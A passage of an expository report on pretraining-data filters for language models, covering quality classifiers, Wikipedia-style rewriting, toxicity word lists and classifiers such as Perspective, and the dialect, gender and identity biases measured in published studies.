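If B's rating is 1 higher than A's, the model should prefer B 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88% of the time. A smaller model then learned to predict the ratings and rated a collection of 260 billion tokens.

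Wettig and colleagues drew pages at random, with better odds for higher ratings, instead of using a threshold. At their preferred setting, a page rated one standard deviation above the average was about 1.65 times as likely as an average page to be picked in any one draw. They also tried keeping only the top-rated pages. For each version, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy on ten tasks. A model trained on pages chosen uniformly at random scored 44.9.

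| Quality rated | Random draw with better odds for high ratings | Top-rated pages only |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Facts and trivia | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 46.0 | 43.9 |

Selecting for polished writing, which is probably what most people would call high quality, helped least. Selecting for educational value helped about as much as training for 50% longer on randomly chosen text. The educational value question is the only one of the four that mentions reasoning, although a page can satisfy it with clear explanations alone. The facts question is about how many facts a text contains, not whether they are true, so a leaflet full of invented lending figures might score higher than an honest one with fewer numbers.

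The choice of question also affects whose pages the filter keeps. Wettig and colleagues used their ratings to draw a random 10% of pages from websites Lucy and colleagues had collected. Selecting for expertise kept 22% of pages from postdoctoral fellows' sites but 6% from people who called themselves "mommy" or "quilter". Selecting for writing style kept 17% for art therapists and 8% for YouTubers and hackers. These gaps were slightly smaller than those for the older filters Lucy and colleagues had tested, mainly because the draw was random. When Wettig and colleagues kept only the top-rated pages, the gaps were far larger.

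They also noticed that some pages with high educational ratings were about schools or universities but taught nothing. FineWeb-Edu's classifier seems to have a similar weakness, and keywords can apparently raise a page's score even if the page teaches nothing. It gave 4.17 to a blurb that praises a classroom worksheet on binary code as perfect for early finishers but doesn't explain binary code.

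### A score for reasoning

If filters reward explanation but not argument, one remedy is to rate reasoning directly. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did this as part of a system that combines 25 quality scores. A newer Llama model rated 500,000 texts from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, including reasoning, and small classifiers learned to predict the ratings.

A text gets one point for a single causal link or a simple judgement, such as an opinion without evidence. It gets a second point for simple argumentative structures or examples, and a third for several reasoning steps and related arguments, such as a comparison of viewpoints. The fourth point is for in-depth analysis in several layers, such as weighing the pros and cons of different solutions. To get the fifth, the text must require "deep analysis and innovative thinking from the reader", as a discussion of complex mathematical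 models might.

The next table compares these criteria with the three dimensions of argument quality.

| Dimension | Covered by the reasoning score | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | The number and depth of reasoning steps; lack of evidence, as an example of a one-point text | Whether the premises are acceptable, bear on the conclusion and are enough to support it |
| Rhetorical effectiveness | Very little (a separate readability score covers clarity) | Credibility, emotional appeal, appropriate language |
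| Contribution to a discussion | Comparing viewpoints, weighing pros and cons | Whether the text answers the other side fairly or helps to settle the issue |

Zhuang and colleagues measure complexity. The reader who points out that the council counted library visitors only on weekdays has made a good objection in one step, which would earn a point or two. A conspiracy theory that connects the council, a property developer and three neighbouring towns through a dozen unproved claims has many interrelated arguments and could earn four. The rubric overlaps with argument quality at the third and fourth points, where it rewards considering more than one view, though a text can do that and still reason badly.

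The published examples raise doubts about whether the scores measure complexity. A favourable review of a jazz album got 5, a news report about a student who died while train hopping got 4, and an announcement of upcoming shows at a concert venue got 3. These are only excerpts, and the full texts may contain more analysis, but an announcement of shows seems unlikely to involve several interrelated arguments. The distribution of scores is also odd for a scale on which each point is harder to earn than the last. About 14% of texts got the top score, more than twice as many as got 3 and 4 combined.

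The classifier's F1 score for reasoning was about 90%, but, as with FineWeb-Edu, the score measures how well it copies the larger model's ratings, including any mistakes.

To decide how much each of the 25 scores should count, Zhuang and colleagues trained hundreds of tiny models on text selected with random weightings. They then estimated which weighting would give the lowest prediction error on validation texts. Educational value got the most weight, at 5.6%, and writing style got the least, at 0.05%. Reasoning ranked 13th with 4.4%, compared with the 4% it would get if all scores counted equally, and it got less weight than the proportion of words without letters.

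That ranking is weak evidence about the value of argument in training data, because the tiny models had 18 million parameters and were surely too small to learn much from a complicated argument. In a test with 1.3-billion-parameter models, selecting by the reasoning score alone raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 45.3%, while selecting by readability raised it to 45.9%. Using all 25 scores together raised it to 47.0%.

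### Newer rubrics for bias and promotion

Two rubrics from 2026 go further and address one-sidedness or commercial intent.

Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, filtered 496 million German web pages with three classifiers, for coherence, information value and educational quality. They reused the FineWeb-Edu prompt for educational quality. Their own prompt defines valuable information as "unbiased, non-promotional, and either well-reasoned or well-put", and gives the lowest score to promotion, biased information and personal views without good arguments. A page can get the top score for coherence only if its ideas are "well-argued".

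This prompt is much closer to a test of argument than the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and a well-reasoned opinion should score higher than a rant. But the word "or" allows a page to qualify by being well put without being well reasoned, so a slick leaflet could pass. The prompt also doesn't define "unbiased", so a column could lose points for taking a side, while a press release in neutral language might keep them. The outcome depends on the rating model, which is again a Llama.

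About 43.5 million of the German pages, or 8.8%, got the top score for information value. About 24.5 million of these also passed the other two filters, and the remaining 19 million or so were not rated coherent or educational enough. Models trained on pages with high information value averaged 38.0 on six tests, compared with 39.2 for models trained on pages that passed all three filters and 34.4 for models trained on a random sample. The small gain from the extra filters gives developers a reason to drop the 19 million pages, even though the first classifier rated them informative.

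*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) gives each page 18 separate labels, which developers can combine as they like. One label rates the depth of logical reasoning, and the full instructions explain how to tell a logical argument from a list of procedural steps. Another rates how far commercial interests affect a page's objectivity. A developer could use the two together to keep well-reasoned pages and drop disguised advertising, whatever their educational value. No label covers factual accuracy, or persuasion or manipulation for non-commercial ends, so a filter could catch political propaganda only through some other label.

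Idahl and colleagues used their labels to audit 10,000 pages from each quality level of Nemotron-CC, a large web collection from Nvidia. Higher levels had better writing and denser information on average, but even the top level contained pages of heavy or pure marketing. Because each page got a single quality score, advertising could evidently still rate highly if the page did well in other respects.

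There are also reasons for caution about these labels. Idahl and colleagues checked them against the judgements of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, rather than those of people, and have not yet tested whether selecting pages by the labels makes better models. When the researchers were collecting ratings for training, the commercial models' content filters sometimes blocked the rating of problematic documents, and the researchers labelled a small number by hand. A company's rules about what its model may discuss can therefore affect a filter built from that model's ratings.

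Some existing classifiers score arguments more directly. *I understand your perspective* (2026) used classifiers that Falk and Lapesa published in 2023, which rate comments from 1 to 5 for reasonableness and for effectiveness. The study applied them to replies in a Reddit debating forum and to language models' replies. None of the pretraining filters described above uses such a classifier. Cost is one likely reason, and it is unclear how well classifiers developed for debate would work on recipes, manuals and news.

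### How far two definitions of quality diverge

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), the Nvidia researchers who built Nemotron-CC, also compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier directly with the DCLM classifier, which favours pages that resemble assistant answers and Reddit explanations. They ran both on one monthly snapshot of Common Crawl. At least one classifier marked 11.4 million pages as high quality. Both chose only 10.1% of these pages, while FineWeb-Edu's alone chose 35.4% and DCLM's alone chose 54.4%.

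DCLM's classifier rejected about 78% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's chose, and FineWeb-Edu's rejected about 84% of the pages that DCLM's chose. The two selections shared only 368 of their top 1,000 sites by page count. The next table shows how many pages each classifier chose from some of the largest sites. "At most" marks a site outside a classifier's top 20, where the exact count is unknown.

| Site | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
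|---|---|---|
| WordPress blogs | 39,228 | 85,378 |
| The Free Dictionary | 20,420 | 4,847 |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica | 14,761 | at most 4,655 |
| Medium | 11,539 | 27,347 |
| LiveJournal | at most 4,323 | 36,521 |
| The Wall Street Journal | at most 4,323 | 7,652 |
| The Atlantic | at most 4,323 | 7,008 |
| HuffPost | at most 4,323 | 5,471 |

DCLM's classifier chose about 1.4 times as many pages overall as FineWeb-Edu's, which explains only a small part of the gap for LiveJournal, a site of personal blogs and journals. It chose more from blogs and magazines, where people argue, while FineWeb-Edu's chose more from reference works. DCLM's classifier may well score calm explanations higher than quarrels, but it clearly doesn't penalize writing just for being personal.

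Models trained on the two selections perform about equally well on benchmarks, even though the selections contain mostly different pages. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on each, and the average scores were 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu's selection and 58.4 for DCLM's. A developer could therefore choose the selection with more opinion and debate in it and lose little benchmark performance.

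For Nemotron-CC itself, Su and colleagues combined three classifiers. They had two other models, one from Mistral and one from Nvidia, rate the same 460,000 pages that Llama had rated, using the same 0 to 5 scale for educational value. The classifier trained on Mistral's ratings marked 9% of the text as high quality, while the one trained on Nvidia's marked 14%. Su and colleagues then added the DCLM classifier, ranked every page with all three, and kept each page's best rank.

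When the best rank is used, a page needs a high rank from only one classifier. In the comparison above, this raised the share of high-quality text to 25%, with a slightly better average score of 59.4. An opinion page has more ways to qualify than with a single filter, although two of the three still depend on educational value.

### Rewording pages in the style of Wikipedia

A page's score could reflect what the page teaches or only its writing style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tried to separate the two. They had a large language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. Then they scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two that Nvidia had trained.

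| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, reworded | Failing pages that passed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, from Mistral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, from its own model's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column comes from the body of the paper and uses the usual threshold of 3. The abstract instead gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. The paper does not explain the difference, but the abstract may quote the figure for the Mistral-based classifier. A range of 5 to 7% covers all the reported results.

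FineWeb-Edu contains less than 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If a similar share of pages passes the filter, letting in 6% of the rejected pages would enlarge the collection by more than half.

Scores rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined, and some individual scores rose sharply. The score of a chatty review of chocolate tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to a pass, even though the review still contained nothing a school would want to teach.

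They conclude that the classifiers respond to style as well as educational value. The claim about style is well supported, but the experiment does not prove that every change in score was a mistake. A rewrite may also be clearer and better organised than the original, and the FineWeb-Edu prompt explicitly rewards coherence and a consistent style, so some of the reworded pages may have deserved their higher scores. To isolate the effect of register, the researchers would have needed a second set of rewrites that were just as clear but informal, perhaps in the first person.

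The rewriting model was instructed not to add facts or ideas, so its changes generally shouldn't have strengthened an author's argument. A writer with a weak argument can apparently improve its chances of selection by sounding like an encyclopedia, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people with an agenda could do this deliberately to get text into training collections. A strong argument written in a conversational style is at a disadvantage.

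Some of the error may come from the large model's ratings rather than the small classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, with three students rating each page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary web text. The researchers picked pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewording, then sampled evenly across Llama's range of scores. High scores are rare in ordinary web text, so the sample included unusually many pages that Llama may have overrated. The students may also have been strict graders.

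### Rewriting pages before training

Some developers now reword pages to get more use out of them. A language model wrote 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC. Su and colleagues had the model rewrite pages from the lowest and highest quality levels, but not from the middle ones.

The model was asked to paraphrase low-quality pages in high-quality English, like Wikipedia's, to remove errors and clutter while keeping useful information. This turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion.

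High-quality pages went through the same Wikipedia-style prompt and four others. The other four produced questions and answers about facts in the text, a condensed version, a passage of extracted knowledge, and a list of key facts. The five prompts turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion, which gave the model new wordings to learn from instead of exact repeats.

These prompts treat a page mainly as a source of facts. The knowledge-extraction prompt instructs the model to disregard anything without "useful facts or knowledge". That prompt and the one for condensed versions also instruct the model to keep supporting evidence and explanations of reasoning, which gives an argument's logic some protection. The Wikipedia-style prompt has no such instruction, and none of the five instructs the model to preserve the author's stance, tone or way of addressing the reader.

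The procedure creates another risk for long arguments. Su and colleagues found that the model oversimplified long passages, so they cut pages into segments and had the model rewrite each one separately. For the Wikipedia-style version, a segment and its instructions had to fit into 512 tokens. The segment with an essay's conclusion may not include the evidence from the beginning, so the model could easily drop a phrase such as "for the reasons above" or misinterpret what it refers to.

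Rewriting the low-quality pages raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0. Replacing some of the repeated high-quality text with rewritten text raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. But rewriting the low-quality pages also lowered the MMLU score from 48.2 to 47.1, and Su and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced false information. They did not check whether the rewrites were accurate or faithful to the originals, or how much variety the collection lost. Their benchmarks also could not detect whether opinions had changed or disappeared.

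The tea review shows how a rewrite can change a writer's voice, even under the stricter instructions that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used. The original begins "Ok, this is one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had." In the rewrite, a "user" has prepared a cup of tea and described it as one of the most perfect they have ever had, so the writer's own judgement becomes a report of someone else's. A few lines later, the rewrite describes most of the cup as "wonderfully floral" without attributing the opinion to anyone, so it reads like a fact.

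Both changes would matter more in a political text. If the library columnist writes "I think the council is hiding the real figures", a rewrite might fairly report that a columnist suspects the council of hiding figures, or it might state that the council hid them. The second version would turn a suspicion into an accusation in an encyclopedic tone, and the quality classifier would probably score it higher than the original.

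## Word lists and toxicity classifiers

Quality scores don't reliably detect abuse, because well-written text can still be insulting. Many developers therefore run a separate toxicity filter. Some use a list of forbidden words, and others use a classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments.

Word lists and toxicity classifiers both respond mainly to wording, so they can remove text that quotes, reports or answers abuse. Suppose a reader posts this comment under the column about the town library: "A man at the meeting called me a stupid ass for defending the library, and he owes me an apology." The reader is complaining about an insult and doesn't insult anyone. But the best-known list includes "ass", so a pipeline that used it would discard the whole page, including the column. A toxicity classifier would probably also give the sentence a high score, because most comments containing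 "stupid ass" in its training data were presumably insults.

### One forbidden word

The best-known list comes from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They dropped every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) explain in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. When the list is used to filter training data, a wrongly blocked word can remove an entire essay rather than a single search suggestion.

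Dodge and colleagues published versions of C4 with and without this step. The unfiltered version has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, and the filtered version has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The word list therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens each, and the remaining ones about 430.

Long pages are at greater risk because they have more chances to include a listed word. If each word has a small chance p of being on the list, a page of n words survives with this probability:

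chance of survival = (1 − p)^n

If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 400-word page passes the filter 96% of the time and a 4,000-word page 67% of the time. Real pages don't fit this calculation exactly, because listed words cluster on some topics, and some of the removed pages may belong to genres that run long, such as erotic fiction. Still, a long investigation or a thread with hundreds of replies is clearly more likely to be removed than a short notice.

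Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed and sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others contained science, medicine and health, or legal and political documents. The researchers also searched for mentions of 22 identities and found that mentions of sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. In a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were not offensive or sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed legislative debates about same-sex marriage.

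Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web collections, because the lists remove harmless pages and miss hatred expressed without any listed word. A leaflet that politely blames a minority for the library's closure would pass, while a furious but accurate reply might be removed.

### Perspective and Jigsaw's rated comments

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments, and the New York Times and other publishers adopted it. Its use then spread to language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw engineering manager Lucy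 Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

Perspective still works as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February.

Perspective's influence will outlast the tool because Jigsaw also published large sets of rated comments for others to use. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reports that the toxicity filter for Dolma, the collection behind the first Olmo models, is a fastText classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. Detoxify, a popular open alternative to Perspective, was also trained on Jigsaw's data. Its documentation warns that it treats profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

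Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions to raters required only one of the two, either rudeness or the likelihood of making people leave. A rude comment with a good point therefore counts as toxic. Of the three dimensions of argument quality, the definition mostly concerns rhetorical effectiveness, specifically appropriate language. It includes the word "unreasonable", but raters have no obvious way to mark a comment as both rude and well reasoned.

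Hartmann and colleagues identify several more problems that matter for a pretraining filter:

- Perspective scores each text by itself, with no information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what it answers.
- It reads only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 90 words, although its published documentation does not mention this. Abuse further down a page has no effect unless the developer splits the page into pieces.
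- Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.
- Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless, a mixture unlike any real collection.

The last problem greatly affects what a score means. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in the balanced set, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of ordinary web passages are toxic, a web passage with the same score has odds of 4 × (2 ÷ 98), or about 0.08, so its chance of being toxic is less than 8%. This is only an illustration, because Perspective's scores are not accurate probabilities even on the balanced set. But it shows how a filter can work well on a test set and still remove web text that is mostly harmless.

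Toxicity classifiers make some predictable mistakes on harmless text. In early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) attributes errors like this to training data in which comments that name an identity are disproportionately abusive, so that the name itself becomes a sign of abuse. Jigsaw published the failure and ran a public competition to fix it.

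Replies that quote abuse cause similar errors. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and the library reader only mentions the word when she repeats what the man called her. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) shows that language software often fails to make this distinction, so it misclassifies replies that challenge hateful or false statements. These replies are some of the most argumentative text on the web, since people usually have to repeat a claim to rebut it.

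### The people who rated the comments

Classifiers learn what is offensive from their raters. In 2019, two groups of researchers showed that this had biased many classifiers against African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that features of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The text was the same in both conditions, so at least some of the bias came from how raters read it.

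Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same problem in five datasets of rated tweets in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. The classifiers they trained on these datasets all tended to predict abuse substantially more often for African American English than for standard American English.

Two years later Maarten Sap, who had led the first of these studies, examined how raters' beliefs relate to these judgements. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans about their beliefs and had them rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed racism against Black people without swearing, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained harmless swearing. The table gives the correlations between beliefs and ratings, with a dash where the researchers found no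 clear relationship.

| Rater's belief or politics | Racist posts rated offensive | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Attachment to tradition | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in one correct English | −0.15 | – | 0.11 |

The relationship was strongest for racist posts, which raters with racist beliefs were much less likely to find offensive. It was very weak for posts in African American English, where no belief was clearly related to the ratings. Black and white raters also didn't differ in how offensive they found these posts, though the researchers had expected them to. Hiring more Black raters might therefore do less to remove the dialect bias than telling all raters what they are reading, as in the 2019 experiment.

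In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, conservative raters did find African American English somewhat more offensive and more racist. Unlike the first set, these posts could contain swearing and reclaimed slurs, so some of what looks like bias against a dialect may be a reaction to particular words.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores for the 571 posts with the ratings of different groups. On racist posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people with weaker ones, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. On posts in African American English, the scores matched the ratings of people who believe in one correct English more closely than those of people who don't, and this difference was clear. That belief is a language ideology, and it seems to have entered Perspective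 through its raters. The researchers call the comparison a pilot, and outsiders can't trace the cause because Jigsaw has not published who its raters were.

### African American English in training collections

The studies of raters used tweets, but the same bias can affect web collections. Dodge and colleagues tested this on C4 with a program that estimates which of four varieties of English a text most resembles. Other researchers had built the program from 60 million tweets and census data. The C4 word list removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English. At these rates, the list cut the odds of a page being in African American English rather than white-aligned English by about 38%. In the finished collection, 0.07% of pages were labelled African American English.

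No raters were involved in this filter. A list that includes profanity and reclaimed slurs evidently produces a similar disparity by itself.

These figures depend on the labelling program, which Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later checked in *Data Caricatures*. They asked three native speakers of African American English with training in linguistics to read pages from C4 that the program had labelled. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages labelled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those labelled with over 90% confidence. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. At least 12 to 15% of the labelled pages shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. The word list's 42% removal rate therefore covers a mixed group of pages, including song lyrics and spam, and nobody knows the rate for ordinary writing by Black Americans.

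Deas and colleagues ran the same program on 12 pretraining collections. The table shows some of the results.

| Collection | Share of pages labelled African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| C4 without its word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The word list cut the share by about a third. FineWeb-Edu's share is roughly a thirtieth of FineWeb's, and the main difference between the two collections is FineWeb-Edu's classifier for educational value. If the labels are roughly comparable across collections, that quality filter did far more than the word list to remove text of this kind, although it does not measure toxicity.

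Deas and colleagues also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower average scores to pages labelled African American English than to pages labelled white-aligned. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is formal. They compared average scores and did not count removed pages, and the pages labelled African American English were about a third shorter. They also used only pages labelled with at least 80% confidence, which were the pages where the native speakers had most often found no dialect. The direction of the result fits the earlier studies of tweets, but its size is uncertain.

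In a separate test, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than lyrics and tweets. The filters seem to penalize everyday African American speech less than the songs and social media posts that represent it online. But few such transcripts are on the web, so their higher scores have little effect on the finished collections.

### Mentions of women and men

A filter can also affect how often a collection mentions a group, regardless of who wrote the pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured this for seven filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, found the names of people, and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They divided the roughly 128,000 mentions in each sample by gender and by whether the person was Western or "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western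 countries, such as African Americans.

The table shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed. Hatebase is a list of slurs, and profanity-check is a classifier that the builders of The Pile used.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
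| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's Jigsaw classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Likeness to Reddit-linked pages | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise that the toxicity filters always removed a group of women at the highest rate. The gap is clear for the C4 word list, Dolma's classifier and profanity-check, but small for Hatebase and Perspective. Perspective's gap amounts to four or five mentions of Western women per sample and may well be due to chance.

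The two quality filters removed far more than any toxicity filter, and they removed mentions of men at higher rates than mentions of women. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The C4 word list alone would lower that to 21.2%, while the Wikipedia-based quality filter would raise it to 22.1% and the Reddit-based one to 24.7%. A pipeline with both kinds of filter could therefore end up with a larger share of women than the raw web, at least among people with Wikidata entries, but the study did not test the filters in combination.

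Occupation explains some of the gap in the toxicity filters. Among Western women, pornographic actor was the occupation with the most removed mentions, although it was not one of their five most common occupations before filtering. For men, the most common occupations were almost the same before and after filtering. Removing pornography reduces the number of women in a collection even if the filter makes no mistakes, and a developer might reasonably accept that. Removing other women because a sentence about them contains the word "sex" is harder to defend.

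The removal rates for the word lists are probably lower than those of a real pipeline, because Stranisci and Hardmeier counted a mention as removed only if its own sentence contained a listed word, while C4's filter discarded the whole page.

The most frequent matches show how crude the lists are. The C4 list most often matched "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The sentences were chosen because they name people, so some of the matches for "dick" may well have been men called Dick. Hatebase most often matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". A filter that removes sentences containing "slave" would discard much of the historical argument about slavery, including abolitionists' writing.

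The classifiers often disagreed about which sentences were toxic. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, so a developer who switched between these two would remove mostly different text, even though both are meant to detect the same thing.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers have become less open about this choice. For ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no description of a method for removing harmful text from pretraining data. Recent reports that do mention filtering often describe it in a sentence or two.

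### Four filters and three guardrails

In June 2026 Stranisci, Hardmeier and three colleagues published a second study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, which also looked at guardrails, models that check a deployed assistant's inputs and outputs for harmful content. The researchers ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from one Common Crawl snapshot. The filters were the C4 word list, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

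The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention four groups.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
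| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are shares of the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, not of all sentences, which is why they are much higher than the rates in the earlier study. Excluding unflagged sentences can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, eight of them because of the word list, and 100 of 1,000 about another group, 50 of them because of the word list. The list's rate in a table like this one would be 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, although it removed 0.8% of the first group's sentences and 5% of the second's.

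The audit's results don't fully support its conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups. Of the four filters, only the C4 word list flagged transgender people and women much more often than cisgender people and men. Hatebase flagged transgender people less often, apparently because its slurs mostly concern other groups. All three guardrails flagged both groups more often, but their flags tended to match the C4 word list's, and that list had been used to select many of the sentences. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects sexual content.

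The most extreme result concerns sentences mentioning Central Americans. The C4 word list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, but Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% suggest that many of the sentences came from a few pages with nearly identical text, such as listings on an adult site. The confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so they would not account for this repetition. These rates should not be taken as evidence of how filters treat Central Americans in general.

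The researchers also had two people judge 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. Their reasons for keeping text included practical information (76 sentences), the representation of a group (37) and first-person testimony (16). They would have kept, for example, a sentence from a film review that mentioned "the African-American drag queen".

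The figure of nearly nine in ten can't be taken as the share of all removals that are mistakes, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be borderline cases. Both annotators were linguistics undergraduates on an internship with the team. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but they wanted to keep most of them and so would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was a moderate 0.46. Some of the decisions are hard to reconcile. An advertisement for call girls was judged worth keeping because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, while a promotion for webcam performers was judged worth removing because it objectified sex workers. The annotators also saw only single sentences, so they could not judge what else would be lost with the page. The result is good evidence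 that filters remove a lot of text that a thoughtful reader would keep, but the true proportion is unknown.

### The harmful text that toxicity filters catch

The best argument for toxicity filters is that quality filters don't remove the text that toxicity filters target. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often sentences flagged by a word list or toxicity classifier passed quality filters. Their Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones (the text of the paper gives 93.5%). The filter based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore left a collection with proportionally more flagged text than the raw web, about a quarter more for the second filter. One likely reason is that quality filters reject many shop pages and listings, which are rarely offensive.

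The word lists and classifiers also remove some of what their builders intended. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to judge African American English text from C4, and the readers found more of it inappropriate or stereotyping in the version that had not been filtered with the word list. Even in the filtered version, they considered 28.9% of the text inappropriate for a model to generate. Some of the text was evidently a caricature of the dialect, including posts by companies imitating it to sell things, and keeping every such page would not represent Black Americans better. But the evidence is weak, because the readers barely agreed on what was inappropriate and agreed no better than chance on what was a stereotype.

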